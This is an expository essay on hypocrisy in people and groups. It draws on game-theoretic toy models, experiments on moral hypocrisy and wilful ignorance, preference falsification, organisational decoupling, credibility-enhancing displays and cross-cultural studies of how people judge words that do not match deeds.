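A hypocrite doesn't have to believe anything false, though a liar who believes his own story may be slightly more convincing. A manager who lectures her staff on punctuality and arrives at ten knows she is late. Self-deception might help her give the lecture with a clear conscience, but she can have punctual staff and sleep in without it, as long as nobody notices when she arrives.

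### What hypocrites save and what they risk

An example with invented numbers shows how much a hypocrite's gain depends on detection. Ten neighbours rely on a flood bank that they have agreed to maintain. A day's work on it takes 6 units of effort and gives each of the ten, including the worker, 1 unit of protection. If everyone works, each ends up 4 units better off. But whatever the others do, each neighbour is 5 units worse off working than not working.

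A person who complains about shirkers loses 1 unit in time and bad feeling but gains 3 units, because the complaint gets three more people to work. If the others find out, a silent shirker loses 8 units of goodwill and a shirker who has complained loses 12. The table gives each neighbour's result, where q is the chance that the others find out.

| Strategy | Result | q = 10% | q = 40% | q = 60% |
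|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypocrite (complains, doesn't work) | 2 − 12q | 0.8 | −2.8 | −5.2 |
| Honest condemner (complains, works) | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Silent cheat (neither) | −8q | −0.8 | −3.2 | −4.8 |
| Silent worker (works only) | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Hypocrisy is best when the chance of detection, q, is below 5/12, or about 42%, and honest condemnation is best above that. Silent cheating is never best. The threshold is the effort of working (5) divided by the penalty for hypocrisy (12). The benefit of complaining doesn't affect it, because the hypocrite and the honest condemner both receive it. If the neighbours punished hypocrites no more than other cheats, the penalty would be 8 and hypocrisy would be best up to a detection chance of 5/8.

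### Enforcement by people who break the rule

When one neighbour's complaint gets three people to work, all ten neighbours benefit, so each would rather leave the complaining to somebody else. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem. People who avoid the work are first-order free riders, and people who avoid making others work are second-order ones. If a group can't get its members to work, we might expect it to be equally bad at getting them to make others work.

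Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in enforcement is surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in the work itself. He concluded that hypocrisy may be crucial for starting collective action and for keeping it going in bad times.

The flood bank example suggests how this could happen. A day's work returns 1 unit to the worker for 6 units of effort, while a complaint returns 3 units for 1 unit of effort, so people who would never do the work may still complain. As more of them complain, they start to watch one another. Once the chance of being caught passes 42%, the hypocrites do better by working too. If a hard winter then makes the work harder, some will stop working but keep complaining, so there will still be pressure to work in spring.

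Hypocrisy also depends on how much partial cooperation achieves. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does best by free riding while the others cooperate. Heckathorn (1996) shows that if the benefit rises steeply enough as more people contribute, the dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each person ranks universal cooperation first and free riding second. A flood bank with one gap may be nearly useless, so a neighbour whose stretch is the last one unfinished has good reason to finish it and can sincerely urge the others to work.

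*Researchers explore altruism's unexpected ally* (Coker, 2008) describes a model by the evolutionary biologists Omar Tonsi Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson in which hypocritical enforcement persists. Their "selfish punishers" exploit altruists but punish other selfish individuals, including other selfish punishers. If selfish punishers become common, they have fewer altruists to exploit and punish one another more. This limits the spread of selfishness, so altruists can survive alongside selfish individuals in a stable mix.

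Eldakar and Wilson suggest that this is more like a division of labour than hypocrisy. In the flood-bank example, an honest condemner loses 5 units by working and 1 by complaining. If some people work and others enforce, nobody bears both losses. According to Binghamton University, this is in effect an exchange in which altruists let selfish punishers exploit them, and the punishers keep other cheats in check. The arrangement only lasts if punishers gain at least as much from deterring their rivals as they lose by punishing. Otherwise a cheat who left the punishing to others would do better.

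The idea of selfish punishment came from a study of people in which those most likely to cheat were also the most likely to punish cheaters. In an earlier simulation, *Selfish Punishment*, the more altruistic individuals became less likely to punish. Worker bees may be an animal example, since some stop other workers from laying eggs but lay a few of their own. *Despotic aggression in pre-moulting painted buntings* uses the model to predict that older male buntings should most often be the selfish punishers, because they are the strongest competitors.

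Bees and buntings don't profess any standards, so at most they enforce a rule that they break. Their behavior suggests that enforcing a rule while breaking it requires neither language nor a guilty conscience. But the model shows only that selfish punishment can persist under certain conditions. A person who cheats and punishes other cheats may also have learned to do so, or may know better than most people how cheating works.

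### Large brains for bending rules

The economist Robin Hanson goes much further in *Homo Hypocritus*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, where he proposes that humans have such large brains mainly because they help us bend rules without getting caught.

Hanson asks why human brains didn't shrink once people had language and norms. Primates that live in larger groups have larger brains, and a common explanation is that they need large brains for politics. A chimpanzee with strong allies can get more food and more mates. But anthropologists report that nomadic foragers have strict norms about sharing food and avoiding violence, and that they punish men who brag or give orders, sometimes by exile or death. If these norms stop anyone from seizing food or women, political cunning should bring much smaller rewards, which might not justify the energy a large brain uses.

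His answer is that norms are vague. A hunter may have to share his meat, but it may not be clear whether that includes the liver he ate on the way home. Hanson lists five ways in which a clever person can profit from such vagueness:

- playing politics over matters that no norm covers
- staying just inside the limits of a norm
- influencing whether witnesses report an act
- arguing like a lawyer about whether the act broke a norm
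- forming alliances to support a convenient interpretation in public

Most norms also come with a norm against deliberately evading them, so people would benefit from being able to do all this while sincerely believing they were being fair.

Clear and simple rules would leave much less room for such tricks, but Hanson observes that people seem to prefer complicated ones. Foragers often forbid sex with a much wider range of relatives than is needed to avoid genetic problems. Many also treat sorcery as aggression that they must punish, even without concrete evidence. Hanson says that Robin Dunbar, a leading proponent of the social explanation for large brains, told him the idea was close to his own view and suggested the incest example.

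The evidence for this is thin. Hanson notes that human ancestors' brains grew most where populations were dense, but this fits almost any explanation based on social life, including one in which big brains helped people catch rule-benders. Rules about marriage may be complicated because they also settle alliances and inheritance. And present-day foragers, whom Hanson treats as "fossils", have as long a history behind them as anyone else. His narrower claim that vague norms reward people who can argue about them is easier to accept. Researchers could test it by giving people a rule with some room for interpretation and seeing what they do with it.

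### Flipping a coin and ignoring it

The psychologist Daniel Batson used a coin for this purpose. Batson and colleagues (1997, *In a Very Different Voice*) asked students to divide two tasks between themselves and a fictitious participant. One task offered a chance of a reward and the other was dull. When the researchers said nothing about morality, 16 of 20 students gave themselves the better task.

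In another experiment, the researchers suggested flipping a coin as a fair way to decide. Ten of the 20 students flipped it, and nine of them then gave themselves the better task. A fair coin would favour at least nine people out of ten only about 1% of the time. Nine of the ten who didn't flip also took the better task, so offering a fair procedure didn't help the other participant. It did seem to help the students who flipped the coin, who in these studies rated their decision as more moral than the other students rated theirs, although most of them had ignored the result or found a way round it.

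These studies had only 80 participants in total, all female undergraduates. But Batson found the same pattern in later experiments, where 85–90% of those who flipped the coin took the better task. In *Moral masquerades* (2008), he concluded that he had found little evidence that people want to be moral, but much evidence that they want to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires.

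People may want to appear moral to themselves as well as to others. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways they might manage this. People might wrongly see their behaviour as moral, or they might avoid comparing it with their standards. The study found evidence for avoidance but not for misperception. On this account, a student who had flipped the coin and ignored the result would avoid dwelling on whether she had been fair, rather than believe that she had been.

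*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three later studies in which 256 participants divided money instead of tasks. Like Batson's students, people said one thing and did another. But they agreed to let a supposedly fair coin flip decide only if they could fudge the result. Someone who sincerely believed he was fair would have had no reason to refuse a flip he couldn't rig. The studies also linked hypocrisy to conformity values, which suggests a wish to look good to others. People could still avoid thinking about their standards afterward, but they seem to have planned to cheat before they flipped the coin.

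### Choosing not to know

Ignorance can serve as an excuse in the same way. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied people who could choose whether to find out if their decision would hurt somebody. Each decision-maker chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. In the ordinary version, the other person got $1 from A and $5 from B, and 74% of decision-makers chose B, giving up $1 so that the other person would get $4 more.

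In the version with hidden information, the other person's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, with $5 from A and $1 from B. Decision-makers could click a button to find out which, for free. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 44% never clicked. When the payments conflicted, 37% of decision-makers chose the fair option, half as many as before.

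Of those who clicked and found a conflict, 75% chose B, so they were about as generous as people in the ordinary version. The whole decline came from people who faced a conflict but hadn't looked, all of whom chose A. If they did anything wrong, it was not clicking the button. Once they had decided not to look, A was a reasonable choice, because both options gave the other person $3 on average and A gave the decision-maker a dollar more.

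Larson and Capra (2009) tested whether people may have stayed ignorant only because they were too lazy to click a button. They replaced the button with two folders, one marked to reveal the other person's payments and one marked not to. Everyone had to open one of them, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The experimenters could not tell who had made which choice. About half of the decision-makers (53%) stayed ignorant. When the payments conflicted, 22% chose the fair option, compared with 78% when everyone knew the payments. Only 27 people made these decisions, across three conditions, so the percentages are imprecise, but the experiment makes laziness a less likely explanation for the original result.

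Across 14 studies, Grossman and Hua found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant, almost the same share as in the original experiment. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined the results of many such experiments and found that 40% of participants avoided the information. Altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points on average, less than half the 37-point drop that Dana and colleagues had found. The newer estimate is more reliable because Vu and colleagues drew on 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people.

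The share of people who stay ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across the studies that Grossman and Hua reviewed, and small changes in a study's design can shift it a lot. In one experiment the share fell sharply when people had to choose between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when the computer revealed the payments unless they asked it not to. Studies with Norwegian participants, with donations and with relationships of trust found no effect. Some people don't pay attention, so not all of the ignorance is wilful.

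But inattention can't be the whole explanation, because some people stay ignorant even when it costs them money, and most readily look when the information can't create an awkward obligation. Grossman and Hua also cite evidence that ignorance can protect people from blame. In the flood-bank example, a neighbour who avoids learning which day the others are working can say afterwards that nobody told him, which would reduce the 8 units that a caught cheat loses.

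These participants hadn't professed any standard, so strictly speaking they weren't hypocrites. But their behaviour shows that a person can act fairly when the facts are plain without caring much whether the outcome is fair. An observer who saw only the ordinary version would overestimate how generous they were.

### Why a hypocrite seems worse than a cheat

People dislike a neighbour who shirks and complains about other shirkers more than one who shirks in silence. This is odd, because both do the same damage to the flood bank, and the complaints even get some other people to work. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) propose in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people feel deceived, because someone who condemns a behaviour implies that he doesn't do it and gets credit for virtue he doesn't have. They favour this explanation over the alternatives that people object to the inconsistency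 itself, to the hypocrite's weak will, or to the fact that he knew he was doing wrong.

They tested this in five studies, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. In the first, 619 people read about characters such as an athlete who took banned drugs and a student who cheated in an exam. Participants liked and trusted a character more if he had condemned the wrongdoing, but only when they didn't know how he behaved. In a second study, condemning the wrongdoing helped a character's reputation more than a plain statement such as "I don't do that".

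If condemnation is a stronger signal than denial, people should resent false condemnation more than false denial. In the third study, people thought less of a character who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of one who did so after denying doing it.

The fourth study is the most informative, because it separated inconsistency from deception. Some characters condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. These "honest hypocrites" contradicted their own values as much as any other hypocrite, and presumably knew it was wrong. Yet participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. In the last study, participants did not forgive the hypocrisy of characters who confessed instead to an unrelated but equally serious offence.

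So people seem to tolerate a gap between words and deeds as long as nobody hides it. But the participants read short stories about strangers. It may be harder to forgive an honest hypocrite when he is your boss and following his rule has just left you worse off.

The flood bank example can show why it makes sense to penalise a false signal. Suppose one neighbour has a bad back, so that she would lose 20 units by doing a day's work instead of the usual 5, and the chance of detection is 75%. She won't work. She loses 6 units on average if she keeps quiet about others who don't work, and 7 if she complains about them, so she keeps quiet. A neighbour who works gains 2 units by complaining, so a complaint is evidence that the person making it worked. If hypocrites lost only 8 units when caught, like other cheats, she would lose 4 on average by complaining and 6 by keeping quiet. Everyone would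 then complain, and complaints would no longer be evidence of who had worked.

Detection has to be fairly likely for this to work. With a penalty of 12, a cheat gains from complaining whenever the chance of detection is below 50%, so people who trust a complaint will sometimes trust the wrong person. Dong, Kupfer and colleagues found in *Being good to look good* that among people who wanted a good reputation, those who described themselves as more moral could also be harsher on others than on themselves. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) links blaming others for things one also does to weaker motivation to help others. So it is reasonable to be wary of a known hypocrite.

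People also judge hypocrites more harshly when their behaviour seems deliberate. Dong (2021) found that people judged competent hypocrites more harshly, even when the competence was unrelated to the hypocrisy, because they saw the behaviour as more intentional and self-interested. Reactions also vary with culture. *Culture, Status, and Hypocrisy* found that people judged high-status hypocrites more harshly in the United States than in China.

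*The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people usually accuse others of hypocrisy when they feel threatened, because the accusation helps them dismiss an unwelcome message. For example, a man who doesn't want to fly less can dismiss a climate campaigner's message by pointing out that the campaigner has taken a plane. This account and the false-signal account can both be true, since Jordan and colleagues explain why the accusation does so much harm, while the motivated account explains why people make it when they do. But if people often accuse others for convenience, their accusations are weaker evidence of deception.

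### What deception has to cost

If people can profit by pretending to be cooperative, it isn't obvious how cooperation survives. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) model this problem, assuming that deception requires a sophisticated mind and that sophistication in itself reduces fitness.

Each individual in the model has a level of sophistication and a set of preferences, which may differ from its fitness payoffs. Pairs meet at random and play a game. If one partner is more sophisticated, it has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences perfectly and can make the other believe anything about how it will play. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences and respond to them. Evolution favours the types with the highest fitness after subtracting what they lose by being sophisticated.

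Heller and Mohlin's main result is that, in almost all games, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient. An outcome is efficient if the two players' combined fitness is as high as possible, and stable if a few newcomers of a different type can't do better than the existing population. Suppose everyone cheats everyone else. Newcomers who recognise one another can cheat the rest of the population but cooperate among themselves, so they do better and spread.

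But an efficient outcome can itself attract cheats. Heller and Mohlin show that, in games where players can punish a partner, it is stable only if the gain from cheating is smaller than what they call the effective cost of deception. To find this cost, we divide the cost of each higher level of sophistication by the chance that it will fool the most naive type, and take the lowest result:

effective cost = lowest value of (cost of sophistication ÷ chance of deceiving a naive partner)

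Suppose two partners get 10 units each when they cooperate, and either could get 14 by betraying a partner who trusts them. The gain from cheating is 4. Being moderately cunning costs a player 3 units and lets them fool a naive partner half of the time, so the cost divided by the success rate is 3/0.5 = 6. Being very cunning costs 4 units and works 80% of the time, which gives 4/0.8 = 5. The effective cost of cunning is the lower figure, 5, and cooperation is stable because the gain from cheating is smaller than that. A very cunning newcomer would gain 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 units on average but lose 4 to the cost of cunning. If that cost were only 3 units, the newcomer would come out ahead and cooperation would break down. Only efficient outcomes can be stable, so no other outcome would be stable either.

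In a stable cooperative population, nobody gains by outwitting anyone else. This is very close to Hanson's puzzle about why foragers with strong norms kept brains that use so much energy. Heller and Mohlin also analyse rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, so cooperating gains nothing. Players with different levels of sophistication can coexist in this game because the cleverer ones beat the simpler ones, but the burden of being clever cancels out what they win. If arguments about vague norms resemble this kind of contest, as they may when two families claim the same piece of meat, cunning could survive in a group that cooperates about most other things.

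The model makes the strong assumptions that individuals who are good at deceiving others are always equally good at detecting deception, and that equally sophisticated partners see each other's preferences, though an extension relaxes this. It doesn't include condemnation or a penalty after exposure. The burden of having a mind that can fool people limits cheating in the model, whereas the chance of getting caught limits it among the neighbours at the flood bank.

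### When exposure works

The flood-bank example suggests that raising the chance of detection above 42% would deter hypocrisy. An experiment in *Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?* suggests that some people do respond to the risk of being found out. People who cared mainly about their own rewards made a greater show of fairness in front of a third party when their deception would stay hidden than when it would come out. People who cared more about others didn't change their behaviour in this way. So an audience that can't check the facts may encourage hypocrisy.

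However, people who stop being hypocrites don't necessarily start following the rule. Suppose each neighbour gives up 10 units to do the work, instead of 5. An honest condemner then ends up 8 units worse off, the same as a silent cheat who is certain to be caught. Hypocrisy is the best choice while the chance of detection is below 50%, and shirking silently is best above that. Exposure would then get rid of the hypocrites but not the shirking, and it would end the complaints that had been getting other people to work. If Heckathorn is right that hypocrites help keep collective action going in bad times, this could leave the neighbours with a worse flood bank.

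False accusations also weaken the effect of exposure, because honesty becomes less rewarding if the neighbours sometimes mistake an honest condemner for a hypocrite. With a 20% chance of wrongly losing 12 units, an honest condemner would expect to lose an extra 2.4 units. The detection chance at which honesty becomes the better choice would then rise from 42% to about 62%.

Exposure may also be ineffective because people can lose respect by openly professing a standard they actually meet. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies of attitudes to lying, with 3,545 participants. Most people lie occasionally, so someone who says that lying is sometimes acceptable is usually describing his own behaviour accurately. Participants penalised such people more than hypocrites who said that lying was always wrong and then lied. In an article for the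 Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Huppert argues that this helps explain why hypocrisy is so common. Even a politician who expects to be caught may prefer to denounce all lies.

This may be consistent with the finding that people forgive honest hypocrites, because an honest hypocrite still says the behaviour is wrong and admits to falling short, whereas someone with a flexible standard says it is sometimes fine. Listeners may reasonably expect more lies from the second person and worry that others will follow that person's example. If so, a hypocrite facing exposure does best to confess and keep defending the rule, and the rule can survive even if many of its defenders break it.

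## How does culture create gaps between belief, word and deed?

People learn standards from those around them, and these standards can conflict with one another, with what people privately want, or with what anyone could do. As a result, many people break the standards they profess without planning to, unlike a hypocrite who knows what he wants and gains by hiding his cheating. Some even profess standards they would happily abolish.

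### Learning two sets of norms

People learn norms from parents, teachers, employers and friends, and nobody checks that the lessons agree. Suppose a young woman learns at home that a good daughter gives her wages to her parents, and at work that a sensible adult saves for her own future. At the office she pays a fee to lock her wages in a savings account. After Sunday lunch with her family, she pays a penalty to withdraw them and gives what is left to her mother. She would have handed over the wages at once if she had followed only her family's norm, and left them in the account if she had followed only the office's. No stable ranking of saving and giving fits both decisions, so she is incoherent, and she has paid two charges as a result.

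Learning different norms doesn't always make a person inconsistent. A woman might speak formally at work and tell rude jokes at home, which fits a single ranking of preferences if the setting is part of what she cares about. A conflict arises only when different norms apply to the same decision, such as how to spend a sum of money.

In 2000, the psychologist Ying-yi Hong and colleagues tested whether people who know two cultures switch between them. They showed Westernised Chinese students in Hong Kong either American symbols, such as Superman, or Chinese ones, such as a dragon, while other students saw neutral pictures. The students then explained why one fish in a picture was swimming ahead of the rest. Those who had seen Chinese symbols leaned towards an external cause, such as the other fish chasing it, compared with those who had seen American symbols, who leaned towards an internal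 one, such as the fish leading the group. The researchers chose at random who saw which symbols, so the students' answers can't have differed because of differences in their upbringing.

Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Switching* describes a 2002 follow-up by Verónica Benet-Martínez and others, in which Chinese Americans who felt that their two identities were compatible also gave more internal explanations after seeing American icons. Those who felt that their identities clashed tended to do the opposite.

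The experiments show that a cue can change which cultural assumptions people use to explain a fish's behaviour, but no participant had to choose between conflicting duties, as people may when deciding what to do with their wages. Other researchers have also failed to replicate many findings that a brief cue changes later judgments, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### A norm that almost nobody wants

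People can also know what they want and say they want the opposite. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. He defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference as the one they take in front of others.

In Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), political positions run from 0 (the government's) to 1 (the opposition's). Someone whose private position is x chooses a public position y to maximise

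V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is the approval he gets for his public position, and it grows as more people share that position. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which falls as x and y get further apart. The formula leaves out how much he would like living under either side, because one person's support has almost no effect on who wins.

In an invented example, all ten families in a village hold ruinously expensive wedding feasts and say that everyone should. Eight of the family heads privately hate the custom. Each head gets 1 unit of approval from every other head who publicly takes the same side, and loses some units of comfort if he misstates his own view. If k of the other nine openly oppose the feasts, a head who hates them gets k units from speaking out and 9 − k − D from pretending to support them, where D is the comfort he loses by pretending.

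| Villager | Private view | Discomfort of misstating it | Open opponents needed before he joins them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Against | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | Against | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | Against | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | Against | 2 | 4 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | Against | 0.5 | 5 |
| 9 | In favour | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | In favour | 10 | Would never join |

Nobody will be the first to object, so the custom has unanimous public support. Then a wedding bankrupts villager 1, and his discomfort rises from 8 to 10. Staying quiet is now worth −1 to him, so he speaks out. Villager 2 joins him, which is enough for villager 3 to speak out too, and so on up to villager 8. Villager 9 sincerely likes the feasts, but with eight opponents around him he finds it more comfortable to say he doesn't, which leaves villager 10 as the only public supporter.

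If villager 3's discomfort had been 4 instead of 6, he would have needed three open opponents and seen only two, so the protest would have ended with villagers 1 and 2. A secret ballot would have gone eight to two against the feasts in both villages, so even someone who knew the result couldn't have said which village was about to change.

An observer who trusts deeds more than words would also misjudge this village, because all ten families did pay for the feasts. Their choices reflected their fear of disapproval rather than their liking for feasts. The villagers are still coherent, since each one's choices fit a single ranking if approval counts as part of the outcome. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* points out that policymakers who rely on expressed opinion face a similar problem.

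Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. The following May, the Shah's wife asked who Khomeini was. That spring, Khomeini, who would soon rule Iran, was telling close associates that the Shah would survive. As the Shah's position weakened, many of his supporters changed sides, though some stayed loyal at great risk, like villager 10.

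Kuran uses the model to argue that misery is not enough to cause a revolution. In one example, a fifth of the population privately agrees with the opposition completely, yet nobody supports it in public. He also cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence. That result fits his theory, but it would also fit the simpler theory that people were just afraid of the police.

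The theory is hard to test on revolutions. If people hide their opinions well enough to surprise the CIA, a historian will struggle to show afterwards that they held those opinions all along. Some Iranians may have changed their minds in 1978. Leon and Tena-Sanchez (2016) also object to Kuran's assumption that everyone calculates in the same way, and instead simulate people who differ from one another and follow rules of thumb.

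Smaller norms can be tested better because researchers can first ask people in private what they think. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found that most young married men they surveyed in Riyadh privately supported letting women work outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told some of the men the true figure, and those men were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. This is good evidence that people sometimes uphold a norm because they misjudge one another, although these men were not risking their lives over the norm.

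### When organisations say one thing and do another

Sometimes no single policy can satisfy everyone whose support an organisation needs. Suppose environmental groups want a town council to reduce traffic, and shopkeepers want it to provide more parking. The council might publish a plan to cut car use to satisfy the environmental groups, then build a car park to satisfy the shopkeepers.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan sought to explain such behaviour in 1977. Funders, regulators and the public expect a respectable organisation to have certain policies and procedures, but some of these get in the way of its work and some contradict others. The organisation therefore adopts them on paper, lets its staff work as they think best, and avoids checking too closely whether the two match. Sociologists call this decoupling. Meyer and Rowan thought American schools, for example, had come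 to depend for their standing more on matters such as certification than on what they taught.

Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, developed the idea in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). He treated talk, decisions and actions as separate things an organisation can offer to different people. In the town, the environmentalists get talk while the shopkeepers get action. The plan may make the car park easier to build by calming the people who would have fought its construction. If so, we should expect some organisations to talk most about the goals they are neglecting.

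This can happen even when every councillor is honest. Suppose three councillors rank a car park, a bus lane and a market square. The first prefers them in that order. The second ranks the bus lane first, then the square, then the car park. The third ranks the square first, then the car park, then the bus lane. Two of the three prefer the car park to the bus lane, two prefer the bus lane to the square, and two prefer the square to the car park. The council's majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each councillor's own preferences are transitive.

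Decoupling is difficult to distinguish from ordinary failure. The council might sincerely intend to cut traffic and then run out of money. To support Brunsson, we would need evidence that the plan reduced opposition to the car park, or that the council never assigned anyone to carry it out.

In *From inconsistency to hypocrisy*, Effron, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) accept that organisations can't always practise what they preach, and advise leaders to plan for the consequences of a mismatch instead of trying to avoid one altogether. One consequence is that employees can seem hypocritical for violating their organisation's stated values, even if they never professed those values themselves. Effron, Lucas and O'Connor describe four experiments in *Hypocrisy by association* in which participants judged an employee more harshly for a misdeed if it contradicted values that the employer promoted.

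### Ideals that not everyone can follow

The villagers who hated the feasts still knew they did. But according to Living Economics, a teaching site, private opinion tends in the long run to turn against views that people can't express in public, partly because people stop hearing them. A stronger claim, from the theory of preference inversion, is that people can come to disown a desire because others threaten them for having it.

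The argument starts with people being punished for a desire as well as for acting on it. A person who can't reliably hide a desire is safer if he learns to reject it, and he may also condemn it in others. Groups can gain when their members reject certain desires. An army needs people who will walk towards danger, and a church may want clergy with no families to distract them. If a group that honours such sacrifices defeats or absorbs its neighbours, its ideals will spread with it. *The Evolution of Prosocial Religions* (Slingerland, Henrich and Norenzayan, 2013) makes a related argument about religion, proposing five ways in which competition between groups could have favoured extravagant displays and other practices that increase trust and solidarity.

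According to the theory, such ideals also depend on hypocrisy, because a group whose members all lived up to them would die out. The arithmetic supports this claim for celibacy. If a quarter of the members are celibate, the remaining couples need an average of 2.67 surviving children to keep the population steady, instead of 2. If half are celibate, they need 4, and if all are celibate, the group has no children to replace its members. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required every member to be celibate, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America but have since almost disappeared.

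The Shakers required celibacy but lasted for generations by taking in converts and orphans. They depended on people who had children, and those people didn't have to be hypocrites, because most had never professed celibacy. The Catholic Church openly requires celibacy of most priests and monks but not of other members. An ideal like celibacy can last only if some people don't follow it. These people are hypocrites only if the group tells everyone to profess the ideal, and a group can avoid that by assigning it to a few.

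There is better evidence that groups benefit from demanding rules than that they benefit when members break those rules. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) compared 83 nineteenth-century American communes and found that religious communes with more demanding requirements tended to last longer, but they found no such pattern among secular communes. Strict rules may have strengthened commitment, or they may have driven away anyone who wasn't already committed. Either way, the benefit seems to have come from people who kept the rules.

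It is also unclear how often threats change what people want. The primatologist Frans de Waal saw subordinate male chimpanzees who were courting a female cover their erections with a hand when a dominant male appeared. This concealment under threat shows that the beginnings of preference falsification don't require language, but the chimpanzees still wanted the female. Showing that people go further and lose touch with the desire itself would require evidence that they react differently even when they are sure nobody will find out.

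### Why talk isn't enough

In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich suggested why the gap between words and deeds doesn't grow without limit, as it might if people could pass on any ideal simply by praising it. Once people had language, learners could gain a lot from what others told them, but others could also mislead them for their own benefit. Selection should therefore have favoured learners who give little weight to a statement unless the speaker also does something that would be against his interests if he didn't believe it. Someone who says a strange mushroom is safe might be lying, but if he eats it himself, he probably believes it. Henrich calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays. His religious examples include animal sacrifice and martyrdom.

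Suppose parents who act on a belief pass it on to 90% of their children, and parents who merely profess it pass it on to 30%. If 80% of believing parents act on it, 78% of their children will believe. If only 20% do, the figure falls to 42%, and a few more generations at that rate would nearly eliminate the belief. Henrich's mathematical model shows that a belief and a burdensome practice can also sustain each other, even if the practice leaves everyone worse off. Believers perform the practice, and the next generation believes because it has watched them.

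This may explain how an ideal survives when most people fall short of it. People wouldn't take the ideal seriously if nobody followed it, but a few monks or martyrs may be enough to convince everyone else that it is worth professing.

Sacrifices are less reliable evidence of belief when people make them under social pressure. A child in the feasting village who sees ten families nearly ruin themselves over weddings may reasonably conclude that they all believe in the custom, when most are spending the money to avoid disapproval. Even a learner who gives little weight to mere words can misjudge a whole community and grow up sincerely supporting a custom that his parents hated.

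### Do all cultures expect consistency?

How much a mismatch harms a person depends partly on how much other people mind it. Effron, Markus and colleagues (2018) argue in *Hypocrisy and culture* that people's reactions vary with their ideas about the self. In cultures that stress independence, such as those of North America and Western Europe, people tend to believe in a true self that stays the same in every setting. Someone who doesn't practise what he preaches then seems to be hiding his true self. Cultures that stress interdependence, including many in Asia and Latin America, define people more by their roles and relationships, so preaching may simply be part of someone's job or a kindness to others. In Japan, for example, people distinguish a public "front" self from a private "back" self and regard both as authentic.

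In Effron and colleagues' first experiment, 88 Americans and 65 Indians read about employees who had done something wrong, such as a journalist who had plagiarised. Participants judged each employee, then judged the employee again after learning that he or she had earlier preached against the same misdeed.

| Average rating | Before learning of the preaching | After |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, moral condemnation (1–6) | 4.29 | 4.82 |
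| Indians, moral condemnation (1–6) | 4.69 | 4.31 |
| Americans, punishment (1–7) | 3.81 | 4.51 |
| Indians, punishment (1–7) | 4.55 | 4.57 |

The Indian participants judged the misdeed itself more strictly, so general tolerance doesn't explain why they condemned the employees less after learning about the preaching. They may have been giving the employees credit for doing their jobs.

A second experiment, with 378 people and a single story, is less convincing. Americans thought the employee had preached for slightly more selfish reasons than the other group did (an average of 0.78 versus 0.39 on a scale from −3 to 3), and people who saw selfish reasons condemned him more. But the effect of the preaching on people's judgments didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Effron and colleagues suggest that asking people to explain the preaching before their final judgments made them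 consider reasons they would otherwise have ignored. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs its own test.

The third experiment compared 357 students in the United States, Japan and Indonesia. Each judged one employee, who either had or hadn't preached against what he went on to do. Hypocrisy made the judgments harsher in all three countries, by 1.36 standard deviations among Americans, 0.83 among Japanese and 0.61 among Indonesians. Culture seems to affect how strongly people object to a mismatch between word and deed more than whether they object at all. This fits *Interdependent Versus Independent Inconsistency*, which notes that the Analects of Confucius and the Bible both discuss hypocrisy, and predicts that East Asians' judgments of it depend more on social relationships.

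Finally, 228 business students from 46 countries rated their most recent managers. The students trusted managers more if they thought the managers' words matched their deeds, and this link was stronger in more independent cultures. One extra point for consistency on a five-point scale went with an estimated 0.54 points more trust for students from the United States, but only 0.19 for those from Venezuela, the least independent country in the sample. The survey can't show which caused which, because an employee who distrusts his boss may be quicker to notice broken promises. International business students probably also have more in common with one another than most people from their countries do.

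Effron and colleagues measured culture by country, and participants' scores for independence didn't explain the difference between Americans and Indians in the first experiment. They think the available questionnaires are poor. That may be true, but it leaves the role of ideas about the self partly a guess. The finding that nationality matters is firmer. For instance, the harsher American view of high-status hypocrites in *Culture, Status, and Hypocrisy* comes from two preregistered studies with 1,374 participants.

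People also differ in how much consistency they expect of themselves. *Culture, Identity Consistency, and Subjective Well-Being* (Suh, 2002) re-examined the old idea in psychology that people need a consistent identity to be happy. In the first study, people who described themselves similarly across situations knew themselves more clearly and were more assertive. In the second, Koreans described themselves less consistently than North Americans did, and their consistency predicted their well-being less strongly. Suh's *Self, the Hyphen Between Culture and Subjective Well-being* likewise reports that self-consistency is less closely related to life satisfaction in East Asia than in the West.

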